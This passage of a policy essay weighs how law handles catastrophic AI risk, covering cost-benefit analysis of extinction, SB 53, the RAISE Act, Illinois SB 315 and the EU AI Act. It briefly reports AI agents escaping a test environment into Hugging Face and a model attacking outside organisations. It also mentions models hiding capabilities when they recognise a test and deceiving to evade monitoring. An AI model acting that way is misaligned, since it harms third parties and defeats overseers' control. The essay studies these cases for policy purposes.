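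"Mandate" is much too strong. It is easy to tell a survey that the law should protect people in the 22nd century, and the question did not mention taxes, slower growth or anything else respondents might have to give up. The reader who called law retrospective also objected that moral views change. Lawmakers in 1950 who tried to protect the future might have entrenched their own views on homosexuality. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, argues that courts can't treat future generations as holders of rights today, because nobody can say who they are or how far their rights would extend.

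These are good objections to giving unborn people legal rights, but they barely apply to AI risk, whose victims could include everyone now alive. A scholar who rejected longtermism still had reason to study AI risk. Some may have missed this because the people promoting the subject so often presented it together with longtermism. The 2024 research agenda avoided the word "existential" and also left out longtermism, which suggests that its authors saw the association as a problem.

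The dates don't support blaming the funders for the delay, however. Longtermist donors paid for much of the little legal writing on AI catastrophe that existed before FTX collapsed, and such writing grew afterward. If anything, the longtermist movement was itself slow to turn to law. Researchers at Oxford had been studying existential risk for well over a decade before the Legal Priorities Project published its first agenda in 2021.

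The group was still small a year later. According to the *2022 Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law Program* (2022), Bliss spoke one morning in June alongside Martínez, whose colleagues Bliss was studying. Shin-Shin Hua, Haydn Belfield and Matthijs Maas spoke in the next session. Without longtermist money, the legal academy might well have come to the subject even later.

### AI as office software

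Many lawyers first encountered AI as a tool that drafts contracts and finds cases, or that invents cases and gets lawyers into trouble with judges. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, the law professor Michele Neitz writes that many attorneys have little sense of AI's capacity for large-scale harm because the legal industry has focused mostly on using AI for research and writing. Neitz worries about the effect on policy, since many government officials are lawyers.

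The profession's surveys fit this description. A 2024 white paper from the International Bar Association found that many lawyers did not consider AI a priority at all, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lawyers see artificial intelligence as 'next year's problem'*. In the *AI and Legal Education Survey Results 2024*, 55% of respondents said their law schools offered classes dedicated to AI, though only 29 deans and faculty members replied. A survey about students' use of AI tools, covered in Columbia Law School's *Leading in AI 2025–26 Report*, found persistent worries about accuracy, ethics and the future of legal work.

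Surveys like these mostly measure what the organisers thought to ask. A student who feared superintelligence would have had trouble showing it on a questionnaire about AI tools. The questions have begun to broaden. For The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026), the organisers asked 85 legal professionals about entry-level jobs, fabricated court filings and how likely AGI was in the near term.

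Chatbots became useful to ordinary lawyers in about 2023, which is also when more law professors started writing about catastrophe from AI. These tools therefore can't have distracted scholars from the subject in 2012. Such distraction may explain why practising lawyers and bar associations have been slower than the professors.

### The claim that law cannot restrain AI

A more radical possibility is that law has nothing to offer. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that advanced AI is escaping the law's basic categories. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that is neither legal nor illegal because existing categories don't fit it.

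Veitch, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, illustrates the idea with AI training. Lawyers can argue about whether a company broke copyright law when it copied books from the internet to train a model. Once the trained system starts making its own decisions, he thinks, that kind of argument stops making sense, because the system is not a legal person, has no intention of the kind courts look for, and is not deterred by the threat of punishment. He compares applying the law to it with reading a criminal statute to a horse. He also thinks states are making matters worse by building AI into defence, tax and health care, where it becomes hard to remove. He expects authoritarian governments to lose control in the same way as democratic ones.

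The horse example weakens Veitch's argument, because courts have long made owners pay for the damage their horses do, even though horses can't understand statutes. An AI developer is a legal person with a bank account, employees and data centres, and a government can fine it, inspect it or order it to stop. The US government used this kind of power in its June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models. Veitch may be right about a system that had copied itself beyond any company's reach, since there would be no owner to sue and no obvious machine to switch off, but that is a reason to use the law before this happens.

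He expects reform to fail too, because making AI's power accountable would mean giving up things like property rights and individual legal personality, on which capitalist economies depend. The same argument would rule out reforms that have succeeded. Legislatures have banned leaded petrol and, in many countries, asbestos, over the objections of rich industries and without abolishing property.

The a-legality thesis is too recent to explain two decades of near silence, and most of the academics Winter and Martínez surveyed in 2021 believed nearly the opposite. It could still discourage people from now on, because a student who accepts it has little reason to spend years designing an AI statute.

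### What changed in 2026

Legal scholars had no accidents to study until 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other developers disclosed containment failures of their own. The damage was tiny next to the disasters that worry people most, but lawyers now had an injured party and a sequence of events to work with. By November, scholars were writing about the breach and debating it in public. That quick response is some of the best evidence that the lack of cases had been holding the subject back.

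Warnings from inside the companies followed. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

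Lawyers can use departing researchers' public warnings in negligence cases, which often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A developer whose own senior researchers have warned of catastrophe would find it hard to tell a court that nobody foresaw it. But a resignation does not show how likely extinction is, and people who leave a company in anger are not neutral witnesses.

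## How lawmakers can weigh a catastrophe that has never happened

Lawmakers have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction even though nobody can show how likely it is. Congress can pass a statute without estimating its costs and benefits, but a US federal agency that wants to issue an expensive regulation normally has to estimate both in dollars. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), then reviews the estimates. Agencies mostly use this method for hazards like car crashes and dirty air, which kill a fairly steady number of people each year. It can also produce a figure for extinction, but that figure depends heavily on some choices that have nothing to do with AI.

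### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Suppose a car-safety rule would lower each driver's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and each driver would pay $130 for that. The rule would save an average of one life among 100,000 drivers, who would together pay $13 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and they estimate it largely from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs. It measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

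An agency could apply the same price to extinction. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $13 million each, their deaths would be a loss of $4.42 quadrillion, roughly 150 times what the US economy produces in a year. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $442 billion, or $1,300 per person.

Official values vary a little. The current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using it would raise the answer to $483 billion. The Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure in February 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Doubling the value for children would raise the value of preventing extinction by about a fifth.

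The arithmetic gives unrealistic figures for large changes in risk. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points would be worth $1.3 million per person, which hardly anyone has. So someone who thinks AI is as likely as not to kill everyone can't use this method to set a realistic budget, though it does imply that spending should be enormous.

The calculation also leaves out most of the victims. Under OMB's guidance, agencies focus on US citizens and residents, about 4% of humanity. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, the law professor Livermore (2022) points out that adding up the value of everyone alive doesn't count the people who would have been born later. But Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments don't need to count future people, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.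 They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

### Discounting

Economists give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for 23% of its full value (1 divided by 1.03 fifty times). At 7%, it counts for only 3%. The table shows the value of lowering the chance of an extinction 50 years away, at $13 million a life.

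| Chance of extinction lowered by | No discounting | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $150 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $442 billion | $164 billion | $101 billion | $15 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $4.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $150 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $44 million | $16 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |

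US agencies currently use discount rates of 3% and 7%. OMB adopted both in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. It replaced them with 2% in November 2023, after proposing 1.7% in a draft, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump directed OMB to bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025 and does not appear to have changed it since. The rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for other decisions, such as whether to lease or buy a building, and do not apply to regulation.

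Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the value of the same 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk from $164 billion to $15 billion, even though the estimate of the risk itself has not changed. The 7% rate is usually defended as the return on private investment. If the government invested $15 billion at 7%, it would have about $442 billion in 50 years and could spend that on safety instead. This argument works only if the catastrophe does not happen before then and money can still reduce the risk at that point.

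Discounting matters much less to people who expect the danger soon. If the disaster would happen in ten years, the 1-in-10,000 reduction is worth $329 billion at 3% and $225 billion at 7%. The period an agency chooses to study can matter more than the rate, because a 20-year analysis leaves out a disaster in year 30. During the 2023 revision, LawAI urged OMB to consider a minimum period. It also wanted agencies to count existential threats even when they are very unlikely.

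### Deciding without probabilities

These calculations all require a probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024), who ran OIRA under President Obama, asks what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921. Sunstein borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on it.

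Regulators can sometimes decide whether to adopt a rule knowing only the range of its possible benefits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall. This approach, called break-even analysis, suits cheap AI rules because an official only has to judge whether a rule reduces the risk by more than some small amount. But Sunstein thinks break-even analysis can't settle the matter if the possible harm runs from nothing to extinction and the possible benefit from nothing to trillions of dollars.

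Lawmakers could also use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much better. Applied to AI, the rule would favour banning any system that might kill everyone, however useful it was.

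The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when people cannot rely on probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can already be sure of, and have alternatives that include outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. Extinction is obviously unacceptable, and the probabilities are at least badly uncertain. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about what AI might do for medicine. Sunstein warns that maximin can impose high costs, give up potential "miracles" or create new uncertain risks. A ban that left military AI to a hostile state could do all three.

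In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposed taking precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. He gave two practical reasons besides uncertainty. People sometimes give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss, and politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits much later. Both seem true of AI. The principle gives lawmakers a good reason to consider the worst case, but no way to judge when they have spent enough.

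### Fat tails and implied odds

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that very bad but unlikely outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If each tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it 20 times less likely, the larger losses add $5 billion, then $2.5 billion, and so on, and the total never passes $20 billion. But if each tenfold increase makes the loss only five times less likely, the larger losses add $20 billion, then $40 billion, and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call this second pattern a fat tail.

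Weitzman argued that people who have little data on how bad a disaster could be should treat extreme losses as relatively probable (a "fat tail"), and that standard cost-benefit analysis may then justify giving up almost anything to avoid the disaster. AI fits this description at least as well as climate change does. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, replied that the result depends on special assumptions. Counting only people now alive also limits the possible loss, which makes the total finite, but its size then depends heavily on the limit the analyst chooses. Weitzman's result is more useful as a warning against studying only the most likely outcomes than as a way to set a budget. The warning applies to benefits too, since AI might do far more good than anyone expects.

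In *Catastrophe*, Posner avoids having to estimate a disaster's probability by working out what probability would justify the amount the government already spends on preventing it. Suppose the US spent $100 million a year on preventing extinction from AI, and this removed the danger completely. For a loss of $4.42 quadrillion, that budget would be the right size only if the yearly risk were about 1 in 44 million. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year if spread evenly over a century. Unless the researchers' estimate is much too high, the budget is far too small.

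A third possibility is that the money would do little good. If $100 million removed only a thousandth of the danger, the same budget would imply a yearly risk of 1 in 44,000. Officials may also never have thought about the risk, in which case the implied probability isn't anyone's opinion. Posner thought a simple cost-benefit framework could handle asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and that all four deserved a bigger response. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, critically examines whether one approach suits such different risks.

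### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can work out an asteroid's path from physics. Neither approach works for AI, so forecasters can only put a number on their own judgement. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, they say, because nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting rare disasters. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, and no disaster happens, both look about equally right.

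In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) replies that officials have always had to work with rough numbers. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000. Engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, without large statistical trials to draw on. Price thinks the difference between Challenger and AI is one of degree. The difference is large, though, because the engineers had designed the seals that failed and understood how cold affected them, while nobody has that kind of knowledge of a future superintelligence.

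Price mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for AI risk. It isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI, but he is surely right that someone who wants to ignore the risk needs to be very confident. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still deny that a survey median can justify a billion-dollar rule.

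If lawmakers count tiny chances of vast losses, those chances may dominate every decision. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises the mathematician Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is true, but he relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

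Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can avoid Pascal's mugging, the problem of a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighing every other concern. If an agency counts only living Americans, the loss can't exceed $4.42 quadrillion, so lowering the risk by one in a trillion is worth only about $4,400. The problem arises when the stakes can grow without limit, as they can when analysts count all possible future generations.

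### The cost of doing without AI

*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI and law, presents an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk. Its concerns, like those in McGinnis's 2010 article, include hostile states and treaties that are hard to verify. It also argues that regulators could not tell which research is dangerous, so they would hold back useful work too. It recommends subsidizing AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build knowledge of the dangers.

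The chapter describes the risks as neither imminent nor probable. The claim that they aren't imminent is much harder to maintain now that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a statement about how close the industry may be to automating AI research. Improbability was never a sufficient objection, because a small reduction in an improbable risk can still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The difficulty of recognising dangerous research is a stronger objection, but it also applies to the subsidies, since officials must be able to tell safe research from dangerous research to know what to subsidise.

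The benefits that regulation might delay are easy to underestimate. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30,000 additional deaths, a loss of $390 billion if each life is valued at $13 million. That would offset most of the value of reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. The 1% is a guess, with no better basis than most guesses about extinction, so an agency that refuses to count speculative harms should apply the same standard to benefits like these.

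### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put resilience ahead of prevention. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. They prefer policies that help across many possible futures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at any one of them could then do enormous damage. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

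Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar case with a formula that multiplies the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. If the fear is that AI will help someone make a deadly virus, the hazard is the virus. Better public health institutions would make people less vulnerable to it, whether or not its designer used AI. Because the formula multiplies these factors, halving people's vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the chance of an attack.

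This argument is persuasive for engineered pandemics, and vaccines and disease surveillance would also help against ordinary outbreaks. It is less persuasive for loss of control over AI. Benthall suggests studying how people could cut off a hostile system's energy and spare parts. That seems useful, but a system much better than people at planning might well expect it. No one can recover from extinction, so resilience has to stop a disaster while people are still alive to respond.

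### Who would do the analysis

Livermore thinks the main obstacle is procedure, and that better mathematics alone would not change much. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, mostly waits for an agency to propose a rule and then checks its cost-benefit analysis. If an agency does nothing about a danger, OIRA has nothing to check. No agency has taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA has on pollution, and most of the people at risk can't vote in US elections because they are foreigners or not yet born.

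He proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, in which the president would order OIRA to lead a government-wide search for measures that reduce catastrophic risk and have benefits greater than their costs. Officials would take public comments and could recommend regulations, research funding or new legislation. After clearing the backlog, they would update the review regularly. OIRA has occasionally taken the initiative in the past. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters", including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats.

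Livermore keeps cost-benefit analysis as the test because OIRA normally works that way, and he fears that officials would see a review based on the precautionary principle as outside OIRA's job. He also wants Congress to give the office more money, since it is already overstretched. The plan's weakness is that it needs a president who supports it. President Trump's first administration required agencies to rescind two rules for every new one, and the order that brought back the 2003 guidance also contains a ten-for-one requirement. A new AI safety rule would have trouble under that policy even if its benefits far exceeded its costs.

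### Measures that pass

Break-even analysis gives a rough way to compare measures. The costs below are invented to show the scale, and the last column assumes a disaster 50 years away.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Cut in risk needed, no discounting | Cut in risk needed at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious AI incidents | $50 million | 1 in 88 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Independent testing of frontier models | $500 million | 1 in 8.8 million | 1 in 300,000 |
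| Better defences against pandemics | $10 billion | 1 in 442,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| One-year pause in frontier development | $300 billion | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 500 |

Incident reporting and independent testing do well under every method, provided they work at all. Even at 7%, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk by a tiny amount. They also produce the information needed to make the probabilities less uncertain, and they don't require officials to know in advance which research is dangerous. Maximin supports them too, although applying it strictly would also mean banning the technology. Pandemic defences pass because they would save lives even if AI posed no threat. Public funding for research on controlling AI also passes, and it is probably the measure that opponents of regulation would accept most easily.

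Whether to approve a pause, by contrast, depends on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the researchers' 5% median would approve a one-year pause, even at 7%, if it removed just a twenty-fifth of the danger. Someone who puts the probability at 1 in 100,000 would reject the pause even if it removed the danger completely, because that would be worth at most $44 billion.

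## What enacted laws cover and require

Legislators who have acted on frontier AI have mostly chosen inexpensive measures that easily pass a cost-benefit test. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties and much larger fines. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

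None of these laws mentions human extinction or AGI. They cover extinction only because it exceeds the much lower threshold of harm they set. All three state laws apply to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. They would have needed a way to shut their models down completely and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

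Newsom then set up a working group, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a new bill on its recommendations. This became the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A draft before the Assembly would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept confidential any assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto and described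 it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York used the blueprint almost at once. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, replaced the original text with something very close to California's. It left out the original's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law also lacks outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

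Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which copies much of the same language and restores the audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will run the same models everywhere.

### Which models and companies

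In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations. One chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to do that many, so a developer might use 100,000 chips for a month. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

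Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or started training a frontier model and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each new model. New York's law originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computation, MultiState notes, but the amendment replaced this test with California's.

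The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its capabilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. The rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, whatever its revenue or home country.

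| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumed over 10²⁵; Commission can add others |
| Companies with full duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Any provider of a covered model |
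| Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Same | Same | "Systemic risk", with no number |
| Incident reports | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and attorney general | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
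| Outside checks | Company says how it uses them | Company says how it uses them | Yearly audit | Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

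The Illinois fines are those in the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition almost word for word.

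Deliberate misuse fits this definition well. Loss of control fits too, since the definition lists evading control and companies must assess the risk even if no one has died. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit, because it involves no single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so developers needn't count the risks of lawful military use.

A legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction can still vote for a law with such a low threshold. The drawback is that the laws set the same duties and maximum fine whether a model might kill 51 people or everyone. A developer may define several levels of danger in its safety plan, but it doesn't have to.

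California's legislators listed loss of control as a danger in their opening findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks, while New York's findings mention only "catastrophic risks".

The AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for systemic risk, which it defines by large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Its safety and security chapter is more specific than the Act, and requires companies that sign it to assess four risks for every covered model: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The duty to assess loss of control, which also has no minimum number of deaths, is as close as any of these laws comes to addressing existential risk.

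One federal statute mentions AGI, but it applies to the Pentagon, not to AI companies. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must study technologies that could lead to AGI, follow rival states' progress and work out how the military should adopt and oversee such systems. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its report may influence later laws, but the committee has no power over private developers. Congress seems to have been at least as interested in AGI's military uses as in its dangers.

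### Companies write their own safety rules

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The plan must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that one of them circumvents oversight. The developer must review the plan every year and justify any material change within 30 days of making it.

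SB 53 lets each company decide what its safety plan says. The plan can tolerate a high risk, provided the company describes the plan honestly and follows it. Once the company publishes the plan, it can be fined for breaking it, so voluntary commitments become legal duties for as long as they stay in the plan. The possibility of a fine also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The confidential summaries are valuable because companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but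 they must say why and keep the full text for five years.

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and can't be paid more for a favourable result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. This is an improvement, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass.

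The European Code goes further here. A company that signs it must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The company proposes the level, but the Commission can question that level, do its own evaluation of the model, and tell the company to restrict or withdraw the model. No official in California, New York or Illinois has a similar power under the new laws.

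The fines differ just as much. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of turnover, while a 3% fine would be $600 million. The state fines matter mostly because a lawsuit by an attorney general is embarrassing and can make documents public. Members of the public can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws. California's law doesn't expressly bar such suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and it lets safety staff sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

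### The weakness of compute thresholds

The states' threshold may already be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The LessWrong user backslashN adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

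If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer because of a few models, and most of the duties don't apply to its other models. It would not have to publish a risk summary for a new model below the threshold, and SB 53 only encourages it to report an incident that such a model caused. The whistleblower section is an exception, because it covers "foundation models" of any size once the employer counts as a frontier developer. Anthropic also publishes safety reports on smaller models, but California's legislators passed SB 53 partly because they found voluntary reporting inconsistent.

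The problem will probably get worse because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. If they need only a third as much each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, and a law written to cover the first model would miss the second, equally capable one. Companies can also train a small model on a large one's answers, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the large model's computation counts toward the small one's total.

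Legislators still had good reasons to choose computation, because a company can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it against a data centre's records. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with a preference for ones that are simple, predictable and easy for outsiders to verify. The department can only recommend changes, which then need a new statute, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself.

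Lowering the threshold would bring in more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill with a 10²⁵ threshold because it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". If computation keeps getting cheaper, he is right that a fixed threshold will reach smaller and smaller companies. The same threshold can therefore miss the most efficient developers at first and cover too many other companies a few years later.

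**Capability.** A law could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as give a novice useful help with a bioweapon. This trigger is the closest to the danger itself, but the legislature would have to choose a test, and tests go out of date. A developer also gets the result only after training the model, when simply having it may already be dangerous. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do.

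Kaplan discusses a cheaper measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that each company use loss, together with other measurements, to set limits it would not cross until it could monitor its models better. Loss alone is hard to use as a legal trigger because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

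A revenue test is easy to apply and spares universities and small companies, but it doesn't measure what a company is building. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion before it had a product. A company like that could use far more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without having to publish a safety plan under SB 53.

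In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, whatever the size of any particular model. A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, takes a similar approach. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would use these criteria to slow AI research, but a legislature could just as well use them to require safety plans and incident reports.

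Spending looks like the best trigger for the few companies at the frontier. They can't fall below it by becoming more efficient, and it applies to dangerous research before a model is finished. A spending trigger would miss a small laboratory that copied a frontier model cheaply, so the law would still need something like the Commission's power to designate individual models.

### When agents leave a test environment

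In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model attacked three outside organisations during testing. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It required a report only if the escape was a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
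- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

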